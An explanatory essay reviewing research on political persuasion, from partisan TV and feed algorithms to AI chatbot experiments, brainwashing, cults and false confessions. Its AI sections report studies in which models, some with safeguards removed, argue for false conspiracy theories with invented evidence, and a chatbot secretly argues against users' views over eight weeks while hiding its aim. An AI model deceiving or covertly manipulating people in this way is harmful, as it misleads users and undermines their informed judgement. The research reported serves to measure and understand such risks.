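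The experiment doesn't separate the effect of watching CNN from the effect of watching less Fox News. It also provides little evidence about what would happen if CNN simply became available. Hardly any of these viewers would choose to watch it, so its total effect on them would normally be small, despite its substantial effect on each viewer in the experiment. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that two months later most participants had returned to their old viewing habits and opinions.

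Partisan channels reach many people who aren't committed to their side. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla report that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Over half of the audience consists of independents, people with weak party loyalties and supporters of the other party.

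### False news and social-media feeds

Total views of false stories can make them seem to reach many more people than they do. Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and studied what those users could have seen during the 2016 election. They reported in 2019 that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to sources of fake news. If 1,000 such users had 1,000 exposures in total, ten people would have had 80 each and the other 990 would have shared the remaining 200. Exposure to Russian posts on Twitter that year was similarly uneven.

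This makes it harder for false news to change an election, because the people who read the most of it tend to be committed partisans who already support the side it favors. But the pattern depends on what platforms show people, and a platform can change that for millions of users at once.

Most social networks use an algorithm to choose and order the posts in each person's feed. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced the algorithm for some users with a feed that put the newest posts first. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

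Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might be a poor test of its effects, because those effects could persist. In the summer of 2023 they ran an experiment on X, which let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously chosen the chronological feed, so for them the algorithm was a change.

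The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between users who switched and similar users who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
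| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching it on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Opinions seem to have shifted mostly among Republicans and independents.

The algorithm changed the mix of posts less than you might expect from these results. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent of what users saw, while liberal posts, at 33 percent, remained almost twice as common. The biggest difference was in who wrote them. News organisations' share fell from 27 to 11 percent, and political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 percent.

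Gauthier and colleagues think the effects last because people start following activists the algorithm shows them, and keep following them after it is switched off. By the end of the experiment, users who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts even on a chronological feed. This could also explain why Meta's users didn't change their views when their algorithm was switched off.

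It may not be the whole explanation. Only about four more people in 100 followed any conservative account, which seems too few to sustain attitude changes of five to seven points, although people who already followed some may have added more. Users who had chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues ruled out differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't rule out differences in personality. The estimates are also imprecise, and the one for Zelensky could be from 1.8 to 13 points.

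Experiments in which people leave a network avoid part of this problem, because participants no longer see posts there from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce Trump's vote slightly, but the evidence didn't meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. So the Meta experiment doesn't show that feeds have no political influence. The X experiment is the best evidence so far that they can have some, but it covers one platform over one summer, under an owner who could change the algorithm at any time.

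### Tailored messages and Cambridge Analytica

Campaigns can try to increase their effect on each person by giving different people different messages. The best-known company to promise this was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. It had obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly without their owners' knowledge. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and design messages to match.

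The company never published a randomised test of whether its messages changed votes. Britain's data-protection regulator, which had seized its files, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. The company misused people's data, but that isn't evidence that it could control how they voted.

Some research supported the idea of matching advertisements to people's personalities. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues described three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's Facebook "likes" to guess their personalities, then showed them advertisements that did or didn't suit them. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, for instance, some advertisements were written for extraverts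 and others for introverts. Matching the advertisement to the person produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases.

Those percentages describe small absolute effects. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched advertisements had reached equal numbers of people, a 50 percent advantage would mean 234 purchases from the matched advertisements and 156 from the mismatched ones.

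Even that advantage may not come from psychology. Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook doesn't randomly decide who sees an advertisement. Its delivery system selects the people most likely to respond, so each version may reach different people. Suppose three in 20,000 of the people shown the matched advertisements would buy after seeing either version, compared with two in 20,000 of the people shown the others. The matched version would appear to work 50 percent better even if both were equally persuasive.

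Later experiments have mostly found little benefit from tailoring. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research in which personalised messages changed attitudes no more than a single generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested AI systems on 76,977 people, found that personalisation added less to the systems' persuasiveness than developers' training and instructions did. These experiments tested political arguments rather than make-up advertisements, so they don't directly contradict Matz and colleagues, but they count against the idea that a personality profile gives a campaign special power over voters.

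Even if tailoring made a message 50 percent more effective, a sender could achieve as much by showing the ordinary version to 50 percent more people. That will often be easier than building a profile of everyone in the audience.

Choosing whom to contact has worked better than tailoring the message to each person. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then focused on similar people. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters using polls and intuition. This estimate is less secure than those from their randomised experiments because it compares voters whom canvassers reached with voters they didn't. The method is expensive because it requires a large experiment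 to identify persuadable voters and canvassers to visit each one.

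## Persuasion in conversation, by people and by AI

In a conversation, a persuader can find out why someone disagrees and answer that objection, which a letter or advertisement can't do. Conversations also tend to hold attention longer, and ten minutes of talk can include much more evidence than a 30-second advertisement. Most experiments on conversation combine these advantages, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

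### Conversations on the doorstep

In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested a kind of canvassing that relies more on listening than on argument. In a trial with 501 voters in South Florida, canvassers talked to some about transgender people for about ten minutes, and to others about recycling. They asked the first group to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then asked whether this helped them understand what transgender people go through. This group became less prejudiced, and the effect lasted at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them arguments against the law.

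Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments, with 6,869 voters, in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In the one on immigration, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes to immigrants improved by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is two points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The effect is small, but it lasted longer than the effects of most of the campaign contacts described earlier.

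These results suggest that evidence isn't what makes doorstep conversations work, at least when the subject is prejudice. The AI experiments mostly suggest that evidence is what makes conversations with AI persuasive.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Canvassing is slow because a trained person has to visit each voter. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once. Much of the research on how well these models persuade began with *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand.

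Researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A version of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later. People who talked with the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

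The experiment suggests that conspiracy beliefs can persist because believers rarely meet anyone who can answer their evidence. Someone who has read a lot about the September 11 attacks may know dozens of odd details about how the towers fell. Few of their friends could explain any of these details, so the believer wins most arguments. The AI could answer the particular details that each person found convincing. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs serve an emotional need, which would make evidence almost useless against them.

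Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations that answered each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than simply telling them it was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its replies to the information in the claim or to the person's values.

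Belief fell most among the people who had been surest of the fraud. This doesn't show that they were the easiest to persuade, because their belief had the most room to fall, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

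The researchers gave the best human persuaders a good chance of winning. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, or from a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

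| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI conversations from the same experiment, where AI did slightly better than its overall average.

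The coaching took another eight hours, during which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could easily be chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

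These conversations all took place by text message between strangers. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice and expression. The debaters also couldn't paste in prewritten passages. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend the listener already trusts.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Studies that checked sooner found that more of the effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that 57 percent of a chatbot's effect on opinions about immigration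 remained after five weeks.

### Why AI was more persuasive

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI write replies of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

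An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted AI, whose replies were shorter, made about 12. Participants thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

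Extra claims seem to add less and less. The restricted AI made 12 claims and moved opinion by roughly 9.7 points, or 0.8 points per claim. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims and moved opinion 4.2 points further, or less than 0.2 points per extra claim. Part of the first 9.7 points probably came from having a conversation at all, but doubling the number of claims clearly doesn't double the effect.

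The researchers don't know why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim may add a little weight, as in Bayesian updating. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about what is on it.

Speed may matter as well as quantity, because the experiment changed both together. A listener who waits a minute and a half for 55 words has time to think of an objection. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked with an AI, but some believed it was a person. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they ended up more persuaded. This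 suggests that people can become easier to persuade without hearing more evidence.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the models moved opinion by about ten points on average, and that models that gave more facts were more persuasive.

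A conversation was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, several times as long as it takes to read 200 words, so participants probably saw more evidence. Being able to reply to the AI may therefore not explain the difference.

The other study, led by Hause Lin and published in *Nature*, had AI systems argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the AI systems moved American voters by about four points and Canadian and Polish voters by about ten. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts and evidence. In Massachusetts, an AI arguing for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic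 drugs raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. As we saw earlier, human campaigners have also had more success with ballot measures than with presidential candidates.

Telling an AI to use more information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to rely on information. Averaged over all the models, the information instruction made no difference. With it, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 under the plain instruction. Perhaps these models already use plenty of facts without being asked.

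Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversations with an AI worked no better than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. This conflicts with the *Science* study, possibly because their conversations didn't supply much extra evidence. If so, a chance to reply would add little by itself.

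The findings about facts are also hard to reconcile with the doorstep experiments, in which arguments alone had no effect. In 71 percent of the conversations with human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. The researchers also cite a recent experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening added nothing to persuasion by video.

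Stories may work better against prejudice than on questions such as taxation, where a listener may not know the relevant facts. The effect of canvassers' stories may also depend on meeting someone in person. No experiment has tried both methods on the same topics, face to face and by text.

### Whether true arguments have an advantage

If people are persuaded by the number of claims they hear, a liar might do as well as an honest speaker. Epistemic vigilance suggests that the liar would do worse, since people should be able to find the holes in a bad argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Another AI system later checked the theories and judged 91 percent of them false.

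In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When it argued for the theory, average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, argued for the theories just as readily and was about as persuasive.

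Participants also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with an idea they already half believed.

True arguments caused large changes in belief more often than false ones. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. False arguments mostly moved people slightly towards thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while true ones persuaded a smaller number to mostly give it up.

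Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly detect inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If an AI makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, the listener has about 23 seconds to consider each one. That is enough time to judge whether an argument is coherent, but not to check its facts.

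In another conversation after the experiment, an AI told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. These corrections worked much better than those in the warehouse-fire experiments, which often left people relying on the false information. But the new corrections were unusually thorough and came within minutes from the people responsible for the deception. Someone misled by a hostile sender may never get a correction, or may get a short one weeks later.

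The researchers also tried telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The next table shows how this changed its effects, along with results for three newer models that the researchers allowed to invent evidence:

| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
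| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The instruction cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the AI almost as good at arguing against the theories. It worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it, and belief in those cases fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85 percent it did argue for the theory, but had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

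0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3 points,

which is close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured. On these figures, slightly more than half of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI failed to take the side it was given, and the rest from weaker arguments.

The 7.6-point result suggests that fact-checking alone may not prevent this kind of deception. An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing suspicious details and leaving out the context, as partisan news channels do by choosing what to cover. The share of claims that were false was about half as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude raised belief at least as much.

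GPT-5.2, a fourth newer model, argued against the theories in 62.5 percent of the conversations where the researchers had told it to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Developers can evidently build a capable model that usually resists such instructions, but someone with hostile aims can choose a different one.

Corrections also changed what participants were willing to post more than false claims did. Participants drafted a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance.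 People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a mistake can embarrass them. Nobody published the posts, however, so the experiment measured only intentions.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

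The AI systems and instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few cases, only a strong correlation would have shown up clearly (above about 0.7 for the eight strategies), so a moderate link between attitudes and actions is still possible.

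Of the strategies compared, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing their attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Letting the AI use any of the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did. This explains the weak correlation quite well, since a supporter doesn't need more reasons but may need a push to act. This pattern also means an AI could raise money or fill a demonstration without changing anyone's mind, much as canvassers can gain votes by getting existing supporters to the polls.

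In the fourth experiment of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another bonus about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with canvassers nor those with AI had a detectable effect on what they gave.

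Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a small bonus costs little. Nobody has shown that an AI conversation has similar effects on large donations or on how people actually vote.

### Outside paid experiments

All participants in these AI experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid most of them to hold the conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure in this way and does not examine whether people think it is legitimate for an AI to approach them about politics.

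How many people a message reaches can easily matter more than AI's advantage in persuasiveness. When Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video about immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive, but they would change more minds only if they reached more than about two-thirds as many people as the video. A video can reach people more easily because it can play before a programme they already want to watch, whereas people have to stop and type to use a chatbot.

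In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot for their own purposes. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

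The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When Kalla divided answers into two categories, the effects were 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument about politics.

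How widely this conclusion applies depends on how often people brought up the policy. Suppose 9.4 percent of participants discussed it, and the covert chatbot moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the open conversation did. The average across all participants would be 0.094 × 0.36 = 0.034, which is what Kalla found. The average would be about the same if everyone discussed the policy and the covert chatbot was about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation. In the first case, covert persuasion would be weak only on subjects people rarely mention, and could do much more harm on subjects they often ask about, such as their health. In the second, it would be weak on any subject.

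An AI seems able to persuade people even when it hides its aim. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, and it still gained many signatures. But those conversations were about the cause from the start. A chatbot that someone has asked for help with a spreadsheet can't make 37 claims about the minimum wage without revealing its aim. In ordinary use, an AI that hides its aim probably has to leave out much of the large volume of information that makes it persuasive.

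Timing may also explain some of the difference. The open conversation took place at the end, so its effect had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old by then. The covert estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is also very small for an experiment of this size. With about 1,050 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views, so the true effect may be zero or a few times larger than the estimate.

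Even one percentage point could matter if it is real, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A company that secretly shifted opinion by one point among 100 million users would change a million minds, and it wouldn't have to pay to reach them. Such influence might also be unintentional. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports experiments with spoken conversations in which an AI with no instruction to take a side moved opinion by 0.37 on a scale from −5 to 5, equivalent to nearly four points on a 100-point scale. An AI instructed to argue in the same direction moved it by 0.96.

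A political campaign doesn't have a ready-made audience for conversations with AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI to exchange text messages with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign cited in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied.

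If a campaign like that texts a million people, 17,000 will answer. Even if the AI raises support among them by ten percentage points, as in a good survey experiment, the campaign gains 1,700 supporters. That is 0.17 percentage points across everyone it texted, about the same as the tiny average effect of late contact by human campaigners.

Tadepalli also argues that AI can't have swayed the midterms, because Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements lack the features that make AI conversations persuasive. The low reply rate is a better reason for doubt, although it comes from a single campaign.

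Simon reports that, once the price of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 by AI and $100 by traditional methods. An AI conversation costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all of the $48 to $75 must go on finding people willing to have one.

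## Whether manipulation can bypass a person's judgement

When AI beat expert human persuaders, it did so mainly by giving people more claims to consider, which they were still free to reject. A stronger claim is that the right input could change someone's mind without giving them a reason, much as malicious code takes over a computer. Epistemic vigilance would offer no protection against such an input.

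### The comparison with software

Some writers on the risks of AI argue that some inputs can probably bypass a person's judgement. A brain is a physical system that evolved for a limited range of situations, and its shortcuts fail in predictable ways. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, including people who know how they work. Programs contain flaws that nobody suspects until an attacker finds the input that triggers them. Researchers have made an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

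Social networks can already test millions of posts on billions of users and promote whatever changes their behaviour, and an AI could search for effective posts more widely and quickly. Nobody can fix a flaw in the brain the way a software company fixes one in its code. Victims might also never notice that they had been manipulated, in which case the absence of known cases proves little.

At least one kind of input, flashing light, can bypass judgement. In December 1997, flashing red and blue lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese children to hospital, some with seizures. But millions of people watched the episode, and the lights didn't give any of them a new belief. Illusions don't control beliefs either. When a drawing makes two equally long lines look different in length, someone who measures them will accept that they are equal, even though they still look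 different.

The comparison has other weaknesses. An attacker can copy a program and try a million inputs on it, resetting it after each one, but a person remembers the last attempt, may grow suspicious and can walk away. Millions of computers also run identical copies of a program, whereas no two people have the same memories, so an input that works on one person may not work on another.

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales at a New Jersey cinema by more than half, and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent, by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. In 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Later experiments have found small effects at most. In a 2006 Dutch experiment, flashing the name of a drink made people more likely to choose it only if they were already thirsty.

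A more modest version of the argument holds that interrogators, cult leaders and swindlers already know how to control people, and that an AI could cheaply apply their methods to millions without relying on an undiscovered flaw. Whether this is true depends on why those methods worked. An AI can easily send the same information as a cult leader, but it would find it much harder to physically confine someone.

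### Prisoners in the Korean War

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950 through Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked for US intelligence. The idea seemed to explain why captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs on North Korea during the Korean War, and why 21 American prisoners refused to go home when the fighting ended in 1953.

About 4,400 Americans went home, so the 21 who refused were roughly one in 200 of the survivors. More than 20,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused to return, though violence by anti-communist prisoners in their camps makes it hard to know how many chose freely. Some of the 21 Americans had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he had hoped to escape racial discrimination. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

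The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. They had survived long marches, hunger and a first winter in which many others died. Their captors separated officers from their men, broke up friendships, and held back letters from home unless they contained bad news. They also rewarded informers, so prisoners couldn't safely confide in one another. They asked for small acts of cooperation before larger ones, so a man who had copied out a mild statement might later write a stronger one himself.

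Schein found a good deal of collaboration but very little conversion to communism. A study for the US Army classed about 15 percent of returned prisoners as collaborators and 5 percent as active resisters, with the rest in between. The airmen withdrew their confessions once they were home, although their own government pressured them to do so.

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, studied a harsher programme, which the Chinese called "thought reform". In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s he interviewed 25 Westerners, most of whom had been in Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese refugees. Interrogators had questioned the prisoners day and night, often keeping them in chains, and cellmates had denounced them until they confessed. Some came out half believing their confessions, but most gave up their new beliefs after spending time among people who didn't share them. Lifton's sample may understate the programme's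 success, since Chinese people it had fully convinced had no reason to flee to Hong Kong.

The lectures and pamphlets in these camps contained ordinary communist propaganda, which had persuaded few Americans before the war. In the camps, the captors also controlled the prisoners' food, sleep and company, but this mostly produced obedience that stopped once the control ended.

The Central Intelligence Agency nevertheless feared that its enemies had a secret technique, and in 1953 it began searching for its own in a programme called MKUltra. For about two decades it paid for experiments with LSD, hypnosis and other methods, sometimes on people who did not know they were taking part. The programme did serious harm, but no surviving record describes a dependable way to control anyone. The agency destroyed most of the files in 1973, so the evidence is incomplete. Still, the agency searched for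 a long time, with ample funding, for the kind of flaw that the software comparison predicts.

### Recruitment to the Unification Church

In the 1970s many parents believed that new religious movements were brainwashing their children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them back. One of the most feared groups was the Unification Church, founded in South Korea by Sun Myung Moon. It had to recruit by invitation because, unlike an army, it had no prison camps.

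The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. About 90 percent had nothing more to do with the church. About 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got a similar result in the United States, where nine of 104 workshop guests joined.

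Everyone at a workshop heard the same lectures and received the same intense friendliness, but not everyone joined, so neither could have been irresistible. Guests had also already accepted an invitation that most people would have refused. Barker found that joiners weren't especially weak or troubled. People who seemed more suggestible often attended, but they tended either not to join or to leave soon afterwards. Joiners were more often idealistic young people to whom the church offered something they already wanted.

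A group with a low success rate can still be dangerous. On these figures, nearly 40 of every 1,000 guests become lasting members, and a group can gain much more control over people once they live and work inside it. The worst known example is Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana where the American preacher Jim Jones had moved his followers. More than 900 people died there in November 1978, most of them from poison. They were far from home, depended on the settlement for everything, and were surrounded by armed guards. Many were children, and others took the poison under threat, so we can't infer from the number of deaths how many people Jones had persuaded.

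### False confessions

Police interrogation can make ordinary people doubt their own memories in less than a day. In 1973 Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old in Connecticut, came home to find his mother fatally injured. Police questioned him for many hours and told him that a lie detector showed he had killed her. Reilly trusted the police and had no lawyer or relative with him. He began to wonder whether he had done it and forgotten, and then signed a confession. He soon withdrew it, but a jury convicted him of manslaughter. The case collapsed in 1976, after it emerged that prosecutors had held evidence placing him elsewhere.

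Reilly's trust in the police made the false test result believable, and he was isolated from anyone who might have contradicted it. He was exhausted, so ending the interrogation became more urgent to him than the consequences. He also didn't have to accept the whole accusation at once, because he could first admit that it was possible and supply details later. In a 2004 study of 125 proven false confessions in the United States, the interrogations of known length lasted an average of 16 hours, while most police interrogations take less than two.

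In 1996 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence without such long pressure. They accused students of crashing a computer by touching a forbidden key, which none of them had done. Overall, 69 percent signed a confession, and 28 percent later told someone they thought was another student that they had done it. When the students had been typing fast and a supposed witness said she had seen them hit the key, all signed and 65 percent seemed to believe they had hit it.

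Here a single false statement had a large effect, but it was about something people can easily do without noticing, and confessing had only minor consequences for the students. They also had a sensible reason to believe the statement, since witnesses are usually right. They were still using their judgement, but on false evidence, so the statement did not bypass it.

### Long-running fraud

Swindlers can control people for years without locking them up. In 1993 Robert Hendy-Freegard, a barman in the English town of Newport, Shropshire, convinced three students that he was a secret agent and that Irish terrorists wanted to kill them. They left their college and went into hiding with him. He kept them moving and told them that contact with their families would put everyone in danger. One woman remained under his control for about ten years. By the time a court convicted him of theft and deception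 in 2005, he had taken hundreds of thousands of pounds from several victims.

Hendy-Freegard's original lie gave his victims false information, which one honest conversation with the police could have exposed. But the lie itself also gave them a reason not to have that conversation. The more they gave up for him, the more painful it became to consider that he had invented everything.

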